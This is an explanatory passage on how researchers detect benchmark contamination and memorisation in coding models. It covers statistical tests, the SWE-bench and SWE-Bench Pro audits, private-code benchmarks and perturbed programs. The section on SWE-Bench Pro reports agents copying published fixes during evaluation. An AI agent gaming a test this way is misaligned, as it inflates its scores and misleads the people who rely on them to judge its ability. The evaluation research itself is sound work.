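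Benchmarks usually come as a file of problems in some arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to favour that order, but one that has trained on it may have picked it up. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. They compute the log probability of the whole file in its published order, do the same for m random shuffles, and count the b shuffles that score higher than the published order. Then

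p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If a tester tries 99 shuffles and none beats the published order, then p = 1/100, so an uncontaminated model would give a result this extreme only once in a hundred tests. If 30 shuffles beat it, p = 31/100, and the tester has no evidence of contamination. Oren and colleagues also devised a version that cuts the file into pieces and compares each piece with shuffled versions of itself. This version can reach far smaller values of p without billions of shuffles.

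This is the only one of the five checks with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, but the guarantee holds only if the questions are in arbitrary order. When Oren and colleagues ran the test on two older or specialised models that could not have seen MMLU, it still flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files, perhaps because those files list their questions in a natural sequence.

To see what the test misses, researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included known test sets. The test easily detected sets that appeared ten or more times but none that appeared only once. It also can't detect problems that a model has learned one at a time from scattered web pages, because the training data didn't contain them in the benchmark's order.

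### Too little variety

Contamination Detection via output Distribution, or CDD, needs only the model's answers. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, ask for one answer at temperature 0 (no randomness) and then for many more at a higher temperature. They call the share of these that nearly match the first answer the peakedness:

Peak = (number of samples within 0.05 · l edits of the first answer) / (number of samples)

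An edit adds, removes or replaces one token, and l is the length of the longest answer, capped at 100 tokens. CDD classifies a problem as leaked if Peak exceeds 0.01. With 50 samples and an l of 100, a single sample within five edits of the first answer gives a Peak of 0.02, which is above the threshold.

Dong and colleagues defend this test by noting that two samples will rarely share the same 100 tokens when tokens have an average probability of 0.95. The chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the average is 0.99, the chance is 37%. A model that assigns high probability to each token of a short, conventional function could therefore be flagged without having seen the problem.

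CDD can also miss contamination. In Dong and colleagues' tests on deliberately contaminated models, CDD was right in 71.5% of the code cases, compared with 56.3% for Min-K%. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, found the opposite ranking in models of 70 to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. On HumanEval, after light finetuning on ten copies of each leaked problem, CDD did no better than chance, while Min-K% was right 70% of the time. The models had learned from the problems without settling on a single answer. CDD will fail in this way on a model of any size that learns from a problem and still varies its answers.

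### The effect of other examples

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, comes from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. They measure the average log probability of a benchmark item's tokens, put another item from the same benchmark in front of it, and measure again. If Δ is the second value minus the first, the score for a benchmark of N items is

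S = (number of items with Δ < 0) / N

An example usually helps a model that is new to a benchmark, because it shows the format, style and vocabulary. A model that has memorised the benchmark has already learned these, and the extra text disrupts its recall. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous.

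On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly. This comparison was rather easy, since most of the seen datasets were broad collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks. However, finetuning models on unseen datasets also raised those datasets' scores above 90%, which is better evidence that CoDeC works.

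However, the method gives a false alarm on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, which scores over 99% on every dataset. Zawalski and colleagues think this is because heavy training for chat and reasoning makes the model tend to end the text and switch to dialogue. A high score also doesn't show that the model saw these particular problems, because finetuning a model on some MMLU questions raised its score on other MMLU questions.

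The largest models often get the lowest scores. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, scores below 20% on every benchmark, while much smaller models in its family score high on several. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models have the capacity to learn general skills, so they depend less on memorised items, much as a mathematician doesn't need to memorise the solution to a particular quadratic equation.

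This is plausible, but it is a conjecture. The largest model tested with checkable training data had 56 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether CoDeC still detects contamination at 253 billion. Sela cites findings that larger models memorise more. A large model might also have memorised a benchmark so thoroughly that one extra example doesn't disrupt its recall.

### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

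The best-documented case of contamination in closed models concerns SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a change. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the developers addressed it, and must produce a patch (a set of edits to the code). The patch must pass two sets of hidden tests, those that failed before the developers' own fix and those that already passed.

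Some of the issues in SWE-bench were vague and some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one. OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this set as a more reliable measure, and developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every major release. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

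The fixes are public and are now part of the projects' code. A model trained on a recent copy of Django, the web framework behind many of the problems, has been trained on code that contains the answers, even if its developers removed the benchmark itself.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

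OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem. It gave GPT-5 the problem's identification number, description, tests and reference patch. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each one, or write the opening words of a reply for the other model to continue. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published.

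GPT-5.2 received the number of a Django problem and part of its description, which concerned a login function that queried the database even when the username was `None`. It named the right file and function and produced the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. A programmer could infer the username check from the description, but the password check is suspicious because the prompt didn't mention passwords.

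Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted these lines, so they belong to the old code, which SWE-bench gives to every model. The quotation is therefore good evidence that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix.

The most convincing example comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which was given only a problem's number and asked for the problem's text and patch. It described the bug (usernames could end in a line break) and reproduced the patch, including the line numbers.

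OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could reproduce from memory, but it does report how many had flawed tests. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

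That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without such knowledge. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI retracted this recommendation five months later.

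### Naming the faulty file

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, had already found signs of memorisation with a simpler method. They gave ten models an issue and the project's name, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 did best. The right-hand column leaves out issues that contained a file path or an import statement:

| Source of the issues | All issues | No path in the issue |
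|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The 76% doesn't by itself show memorisation, because projects tend to name files after what they do, and an experienced Django developer could probably name the right file quite often. The drop from 76% to 59% within the same projects is stronger evidence, but it could have other causes. OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified problems partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the file easier to guess, and some newer issues may concern files that didn't exist when o3 was trained.

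Liang and colleagues also argue that the models know SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well. The table only weakly supports this, since o3 did nearly as well on the seven other projects as on newer issues from the original 12.

In their other experiments, models had to write code. In one, they removed the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the real fix on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. In another, they showed models only the lines just before an edit. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 31.6% of the problems, and the lowest figure among eight models was 11.7%. Some of these passages may be short and ordinary enough to guess, and this experiment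 had no comparison with newer issues, so the true rate of recitation is probably lower.

### From traces to conclusions

A problem that passes every check may still have been in the training data. The order test misses single copies, and CDD misses models that learn without reciting. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods and reports that reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good answers, can conceal contamination. Semantic duplicates may leave no recognisable text to recite. Claude 4 Opus failed to recite an edit in 68% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, yet all of those fixes had been public for more than a year before its release.

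A model's ability to recite a solution also doesn't prove that it used its memory to solve the problem. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal SWE-bench Verified issues to models piece by piece and watch for details that the prompts hadn't yet given. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the problems and recalled specifics of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

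They then disguised the projects by renaming things consistently, reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. The models' pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's pass rate, for example, fell from 72.8% to 66.8%. It should have fallen much further if most of the model's successes had depended on memorised names and layouts. However, the model may still have recognised some bugs despite the changes.

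Memorisation is easier to detect when an answer contains something the model could hardly have derived, and SWE-bench's faulty tests require such details. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 implemented it after writing in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The name almost certainly came from memory, though GPT-5.2 may still have worked out the code behind it.

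## Do new or private problems give a clean test?

If nobody can be sure what a model remembers, testers can use held-out problems, which were not in its training data. They can take problems published after the training cutoff, the date the model's training data ends. They can also write tasks about private code that was never on the public internet, or have a program generate new problems on demand.

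### Problems newer than the model

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from contests held on the programming sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each contest. It tests each model only on problems dated after the model's training cutoff. The set has to keep growing because each new model has a later cutoff, so some of the older problems can't be used to test it. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the benchmark from Python to other languages.

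Dated problems also let a tester look for leakage. If a model does much better on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, it may have trained on the earlier ones. Informal tests of GPT-4 found a large drop of this kind on Codeforces problems. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) then studied GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a cutoff of September 2021, more systematically. It used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and puzzles from Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming, and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. Among problems from before the cutoff, the models did better on those with more mentions, even after allowing for difficulty. Among later problems, the link disappeared. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the earlier problems, although the later ones had had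 less than two years to collect mentions, which would make a link harder to detect.

Jain and colleagues found even sharper drops. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023, its official cutoff, onward. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff came before all of the problems, and its score didn't drop this way, so harder contests probably don't explain the other models' drops. All the models' scores stayed fairly level on AtCoder problems, which suggests that the leaked material came mostly from LeetCode.

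The LiveCodeBench paper also compares its easy problems with HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Closed models scored about the same on both, so the new problems weren't just harder for every model.

### Reading a drop at the cutoff

A model's score can drop after its training cutoff for reasons other than leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out that a score on dated questions combines skill, leakage and recency, meaning legitimate knowledge that is better for some periods than for others. Before the cutoff, a tester sees only the total. Zhang and Stadie prove that any division of this total into leakage and legitimate score fits the data equally well, and that more questions don't help. A tester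 therefore can't prove leakage from a drop or rule it out from a flat curve.

One way around the problem is to compare the model with control models whose own cutoffs are elsewhere. If s is a score, m the model and c the controls, the jump at the cutoff is

J = (s_m − s_c) before − (s_m − s_c) after

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from just before its cutoff and 40% of those from just after, while the controls fall from 70% to 60%. Then J = (60 − 70) − (40 − 60) = 10 points. The controls' 10-point drop accounts for half of the model's 20-point drop, and leakage could explain the rest.

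Zhang and Stadie applied this to a later LiveCodeBench set of 1,055 problems, using models with 2025 cutoffs as controls. The jump at each model's own cutoff was 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates they tried. This is close to the strongest evidence that dates can provide, but both models are from 2024.

For 2026 models, the evidence comes mostly from forecasting questions. Zhang and Stadie asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised the outcomes, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions. The usual check would therefore have flagged those four for leakage. When the researchers used only questions from the same short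 period for all five models, the gaps nearly vanished.

They then used controls to look for jumps in four recent models. None had a significant jump at its own cutoff, though the comparison was too imprecise to exclude small amounts of leakage. A second comparison, with forecasts that earlier GPT models had made in real time, showed a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. The LiveCodeBench problems end by mid-2025, so they can't be used to test for the same jump in code.

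Rewriting the problems can also hide a drop. In an experiment in *Test of Time* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the statements of 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the originals but not on the rewritten versions. The models' training data hadn't changed, so a flat curve on reworded problems is very weak evidence against contamination.

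### Private code

JetBrains, which develops the programming language Kotlin, has tested AI agents on code it never published. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using software called a harness that gives it files, tools and feedback. JetBrains' *The Kotlin Benchmark* describes 100 tasks, mainly bug fixes and restructuring across several files. Seventy come from 25 open-source projects on GitHub, and 30 come from JetBrains' private code. Each of 13 agents attempted every task three times, with a limit of 30 minutes.

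In the results that JetBrains (2026) published on 20 November, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 75.3%. Antipov (2026), in *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, gives some of the scores separately for open and private tasks. The open scores for DeepSeek and Gemini below follow from their overall scores:

| Model | 70 open tasks | 30 private tasks | Difference in points |
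|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.2% | 44.4% | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.8% | 53.3% | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.5% | 58.9% | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 60.0% | 3.9 |

Each model's score on the private tasks comes from 90 runs. Gemini succeeded in 14 more runs than Fable, but the three runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the ranking on private tasks could be partly luck. The drops in Fable's and Opus's scores are too large to be explained by luck.

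The difference in results between the private and open tasks might still have little to do with memory. All 30 private tasks concern backend code (the server side of an application), compared with only 20 of the open ones, and the private tasks may be harder. Agents also had internet access only for the private tasks, though that should have helped them there if it made any difference.

Harder tasks should hurt every model, but not equally, so Gemini's loss of only four points doesn't rule out that the new problems were harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores on two versions of a benchmark for which open-source maintainers set the grading criteria. In the newer version, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the grading is stricter. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%.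 Cognition sells a coding agent, but that has no obvious bearing on this pattern.

On FrontierCode, the two models with the highest scores lost the least, but on the Kotlin tasks, the two with the highest scores on open tasks lost the most. This would be expected if their training data had included the open projects. JetBrains considers this a possible explanation, according to Antipov, and plans to check whether models reproduced memorised fixes. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Outsiders can't inspect the private tasks, and JetBrains has a commercial interest in the ranking, where its own agent, Junie, came fifth.

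Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a smaller test that uses only private code, which the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, the agent must repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The test has only ten tasks, and eight agents attempted each one eight times, for 640 runs.

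Five of the same models also appear in a coding test that Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, reported in the same month:

| Model | Real-SWE | Ruby on Rails test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | 92% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.8% | 79% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.8% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.8% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% | 84% |

The difference between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the tests differ in many other ways. Real-SWE tasks can involve several connected services, and Specific Labs describes its prompts as "slightly underspecified". A fair comparison would need public tasks independently shown to be as difficult as the private ones, for example by having the same engineers attempt both sets.

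The Real-SWE scores are also fragile. Going from never solving one task to always solving it would raise a model's score by ten points. Fable leads GPT-6 Astra, which scored 33.8%, by four successful runs out of 80. A company that pays for access to private code also has an interest in showing that public tests miss something.

### Answers within reach

Keeping a solution out of the training data doesn't help if the agent can find it during the test. This is a particular problem for SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks come from changes the projects' developers have already made, so the fixes are public.

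In June 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, compared models' scores with and without access to the published fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that without access, Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and the GPT models that Cursor tested generally had smaller gaps too.

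An automated audit found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes in the ordinary setting, or about 55% of all tasks, relied on a published fix. Removing access to the fixes lowered its success rate by only 14 points. If nothing else changed, Opus could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. A copied answer therefore doesn't show that a model could have solved the task itself, but it is also poor evidence that the model couldn't have.

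The lower scores aren't a clean test either. The restrictions may have blocked legitimate uses of the internet, in which case the drop overstates copying. They also can't remove what a model remembers from training, so some of the remaining 73% may be recall. Cursor has its own benchmark based on private code to promote, but the comparison doesn't favour the company's own model, Composer, which had the largest gap in the study.

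The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Tests that are wrong

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the public set, which OpenAI then reviewed twice. In the first review, a researcher working with AI agents made the final judgement and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the set is broken.

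The faults fall into four groups. Some tests require details that aren't in the instructions. Some instructions leave out a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer, and others point towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI attributes much of this to the fact that developers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and never meant them to judge other solutions.

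*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This doesn't really conflict with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy.

The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound. If they are right, at least 14 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Tests that check too little could account for about nine of these points, since this was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks. The other five or so would have to come from tasks with unfair tests or bad instructions. A model can pass such a task by guessing what the developers wanted, or by remembering or looking up what they did.

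New and private tasks can have the same faults, and fewer people can spot them in private tasks. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leakage, and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists. Private benchmarks could publish most of this without releasing their code.

### Unseen and novel

Generating problems on demand avoids the wait for new contests. In *Generating Unseen Code Tests In Infinitum*, Zalmanovici, Raz and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that turns existing code into step-by-step English, with lines such as "If var3 is greater than var4 then return 'Dasha'". A model then turns the English back into Python. On 135 problems, GPT-4o's programs passed every test in 93% of cases, compared with 41% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

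No model had seen these instructions, but the programs behind them were old Codeforces solutions. The instructions also spelled out the algorithm, so the test measured how well models follow steps. Most of the models sometimes mishandled a loop that counts down and skips certain cases. They lowered the counter at the end of the loop but not before a skip, so the program ran forever. A model that kept track of the program's state would not make this mistake.

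Problems with recent release dates can be old in the same way. Suppose a contest next month includes a problem about a van with a single door. The input is a log of parcels loaded and delivered, and the program must check that every delivery takes the parcel loaded most recently and that the van ends up empty. The story and the tests are new, so the problem counts as unseen for every current model. But the ten-line bracket checker solves it if loadings are treated as opening brackets and deliveries as closing ones.

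A problem is unseen if neither it nor its solution was in the training data. A date or a private repository can establish this fairly well, provided the stated cutoff is accurate. Roberts and colleagues note that GPT-4 had trained on a small amount of material from after its official cutoff. Jain and colleagues claim only that a model hasn't encountered "the exact problem".

A model that solves an unseen problem therefore can't be reciting that problem's solution, but it may be retrieving a known algorithm or adapting a semantic duplicate's solution. It might solve the van problem because it has an abstract model of nesting, or because its training data had dozens of stories about stacks.

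A problem is novel only if nothing in the training data shows how to solve it. To establish that, a tester would have to decide how close a match must be to count and then search all of the data, which outsiders can't do for most leading models. A problem can also be partly novel. The rules about who pays tax in Real-SWE's billing task may exist in no other program, but the service is written in TypeScript with a widely used framework, and a model will have been trained on thousands of public projects that look much like the rest of it.

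## What happens when a familiar problem is altered?

Another way to test for memorisation is to change a problem that a model has probably seen. Some changes preserve the program's meaning, such as renaming variables, rewording the description or supplying the same data in another format. Others change the meaning, such as using a different operator, a different loop bound or a new rule for the programming language. If a model represents the program abstractly, it should do equally well when the meaning stays the same and give a different answer when the meaning changes.

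Take this function:

```python
def count_over_5(items):
    total = 0
    for x in items:
        if x > 5:
            total += 1
    return total
```

For the list `[3, 5, 5, 7]`, the program returns 1. Renaming `total` does not change the result. Changing `>` to `>=` makes the result 3, because both 5s now count. If a model still answers 1, it has given the original program's answer to the altered program. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) call this reversion in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*. It is more informative than an ordinary mistake, because a model that had miscounted could have given any wrong number.

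### The same meaning in another form

Maveli and colleagues, who distinguish recitation, retrieval and synthesis, built a benchmark called AlgoREval to test retrieval. It has 599 problems, which cover 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. For problems about graphs (networks of points joined by lines), it also varies the input format. Three points in a row can be an edge list, which names each joined pair:

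```
[(0, 1), (1, 2)]
```

They can also be an adjacency matrix, a grid with a 1 wherever two points are joined:

```
[[0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0]]
```

Maveli and colleagues report that pass rates fell by more than 10 percentage points when the input changed from an edge list to a matrix. They take this as a sign that retrieval depends on surface form. This is reasonable evidence, but code for the matrix also has to scan a grid and skip the empty cells, so some of the drop may come from that extra work.

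The models were also small. Thirteen were open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The paper gives 41.2% as the mean pass rate for all 15, but that is the mean for the 13 open models. The mean for all 15 is 45.5%. Scores range from 12.9% to 88.0%, so one can infer little from the average about any one model, and even less about the leading models of 2026.

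When Maveli and colleagues added working code from GitHub to the prompt, the open models' average fell slightly, from 41.2% to 40.9%. On the 219 hardest problems, it rose from 12.9% to 16.9%. The paper is inconsistent about whether all the problems or only 431 of them received such code. Even so, the result suggests that many failures came from trouble adapting algorithms to the task, because the code should have helped a lot if the models had just failed to recall them.

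In other tests of this kind, a model must predict what a program will output. CRUXEval, for example, supplies a short Python function and an input. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) altered CRUXEval's inputs and, separately, rewrote its programs without changing their meaning. Scores generally fell a little, but GPT-5.2's fell substantially. This was surprising for what was then a leading model, and the paper leaves the cause to future research.

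*RepoReasoner* (2026) uses code from larger projects. Seven models lost between 3.0 and 8.8 points on versions with the same logic but different inputs and outputs. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, dropped from 69.1% to 65.0%. The paper takes the drops to confirm that memorisation contributes to success. This is too strong, since a new input can also be harder to trace through the code.

### One changed operator

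Yang and colleagues made small edits that changed a program's output. They generated every version of the program that a single edit could produce, such as changing `+` to `-`, `<` to `<=`, or 1 to 0. They kept the versions that ran without error and gave a new result. To keep the altered program about as complex as the original, they then chose the version that executed the set of lines most similar to the original's.

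They tested ten models, released between November 2023 and March 2025, on three kinds of program. The first was 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, most of which GPT-4o had thought up and all of which it had written. The second was 100 list functions that they sampled at random from a small language of their own and translated into Python. The third was solutions from LeetCode contests. These are some of the results for the list functions, in percent:

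| Model | Common, original | Common, altered | Reversion on altered | Random, original | Random, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

The reversion figures leave out programs that return true or false, where any wrong answer would count as reversion.

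The edits did not lower scores on the random functions, as would be expected if they simply made programs harder. The older models' losses on common functions therefore probably come from familiarity with the originals. The problem was worse with longer programs. On altered functions of around 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder 33B reverted to the original 77% of the time.

But a program can be familiar to a model that wasn't trained on it. On LeetCode solutions that postdate every model's training cutoff, GPT-4o scored 89.4% on the originals and 79.6% on the altered versions, and reverted on 8.6% of the altered ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that new human-written code still follows common patterns. Reversion is therefore good evidence that a model reuses patterns, but poor evidence that the test programs were in its training data.

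The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out long working before they answer, hardly reverted. This may be because a model that works through a loop step by step has to deal with each comparison as written. Newer training data probably isn't the reason, since o3-mini and GPT-4o have the same approximate cutoff, October 2023.

Yang and colleagues also showed models both versions of a program, without mentioning that one was altered, and asked them to predict the output of whichever they were more confident about. o3-mini picked the original 97.4% of the time with common functions and 50.8% with random functions. It still distinguished the familiar programs from the altered ones, but this no longer affected its accuracy.

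This is strong evidence that reasoning models can follow a program's rules even when those rules conflict with a familiar pattern. It is weaker evidence of full abstract modelling, because a model can trace a program line by line without finding an invariant, and it doesn't have to write any code.

### One changed requirement

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adapt when they have to write the program themselves, in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (originally titled *Memorize or Generalize?*). They used a method called code rewriting, in which GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in a problem's reference solution, then wrote a matching description that stayed as close as possible to the original wording. The problems came from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks.

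Zhang and colleagues distinguish harmful memorisation from ordinary reuse. A model can reuse most of an old solution and still be right, so they count reuse as harmful only when the model also fails the new task. If A is accuracy on the original tasks and B is accuracy on the rewritten ones, their index is

drop = max(0, 1 − B/A)

index = similarity × drop

where similarity measures how closely the model's answers to the rewritten tasks resemble the original solutions, from 0 to 1.

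Llama 4 Maverick, for example, solved 48.6% of the original BigCodeBench tasks but only about 29.4% of the rewritten ones, a relative drop of 0.395. Multiplying that drop by its similarity of 0.236 gives an index of about 0.093. On the easier MBPP+ tasks, its accuracy fell only from 77.5% to about 75.1%.

To check whether the new wording was to blame, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword the original problems without changing the task. These are the mean drops across models:

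| Change | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.000 | 0.054 |
| One piece of logic | 0.118 | 0.459 |

Wording clearly explains little of the drop. On BigCodeBench, the models lost nearly half of their accuracy when one piece of logic changed.

It is less clear that they failed because they were copying. In the Qwen 2.5 family, similarity often stayed high or rose as models got larger, while the drop generally shrank. On MBPP+, the 32-billion-parameter general model had no drop. Apparently it could keep the familiar parts of a solution and change the part that mattered. The index also multiplies two averages, so it can be above zero even if the answers that resemble old solutions are all correct and the failures look quite different. Zhang and colleagues also report a version calculated problem by problem, which avoids this.

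Their finetuning experiment is another reason not to equate the index with memorised answers. Training Llama 3.1 8B on reference solutions to some BigCodeBench tasks raised its accuracy on other tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, but it also raised its index on them from 0.072 to 0.182. The model hadn't trained on solutions to those other tasks, so it presumably came to rely more on general solution patterns. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded code that worked, raised accuracy to 26.8% and the index only to 0.080.

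The main comparison included no reasoning models, so the results can't show whether the improvement Yang and colleagues found extends to writing code.

### New rules for the language

A tester can also keep the program the same and change the rules of the language. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues invented ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. The expression `[3, 5, 5, 7][1]` gives 5 in Python but 3 in ThonPy. They changed the usual rules for 11 kinds of task, including this one. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. They also asked much simpler questions, such as looking up one item in a list, to check whether the models had understood the new rule.

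Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, swapped the names of Python's built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, a program must call `print` to get a length and `len` to display something. They made 1,000 such problems from functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities that models gave to a continuation that respected the swap and one that ignored it. Every model preferred the continuation that ignored the swap. In the original GPT-3 family, larger models preferred it more strongly.

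Chat models had to choose between the two versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

More recent models do far better on similar tests. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, used a small language resembling C and put its formal rules in the prompt. In one variant, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In the other, symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. The models had to predict the final values of a program's variables. These are results for short programs, with one of the two rule notations that the researchers tried:

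| Model | Normal rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to reason in steps | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

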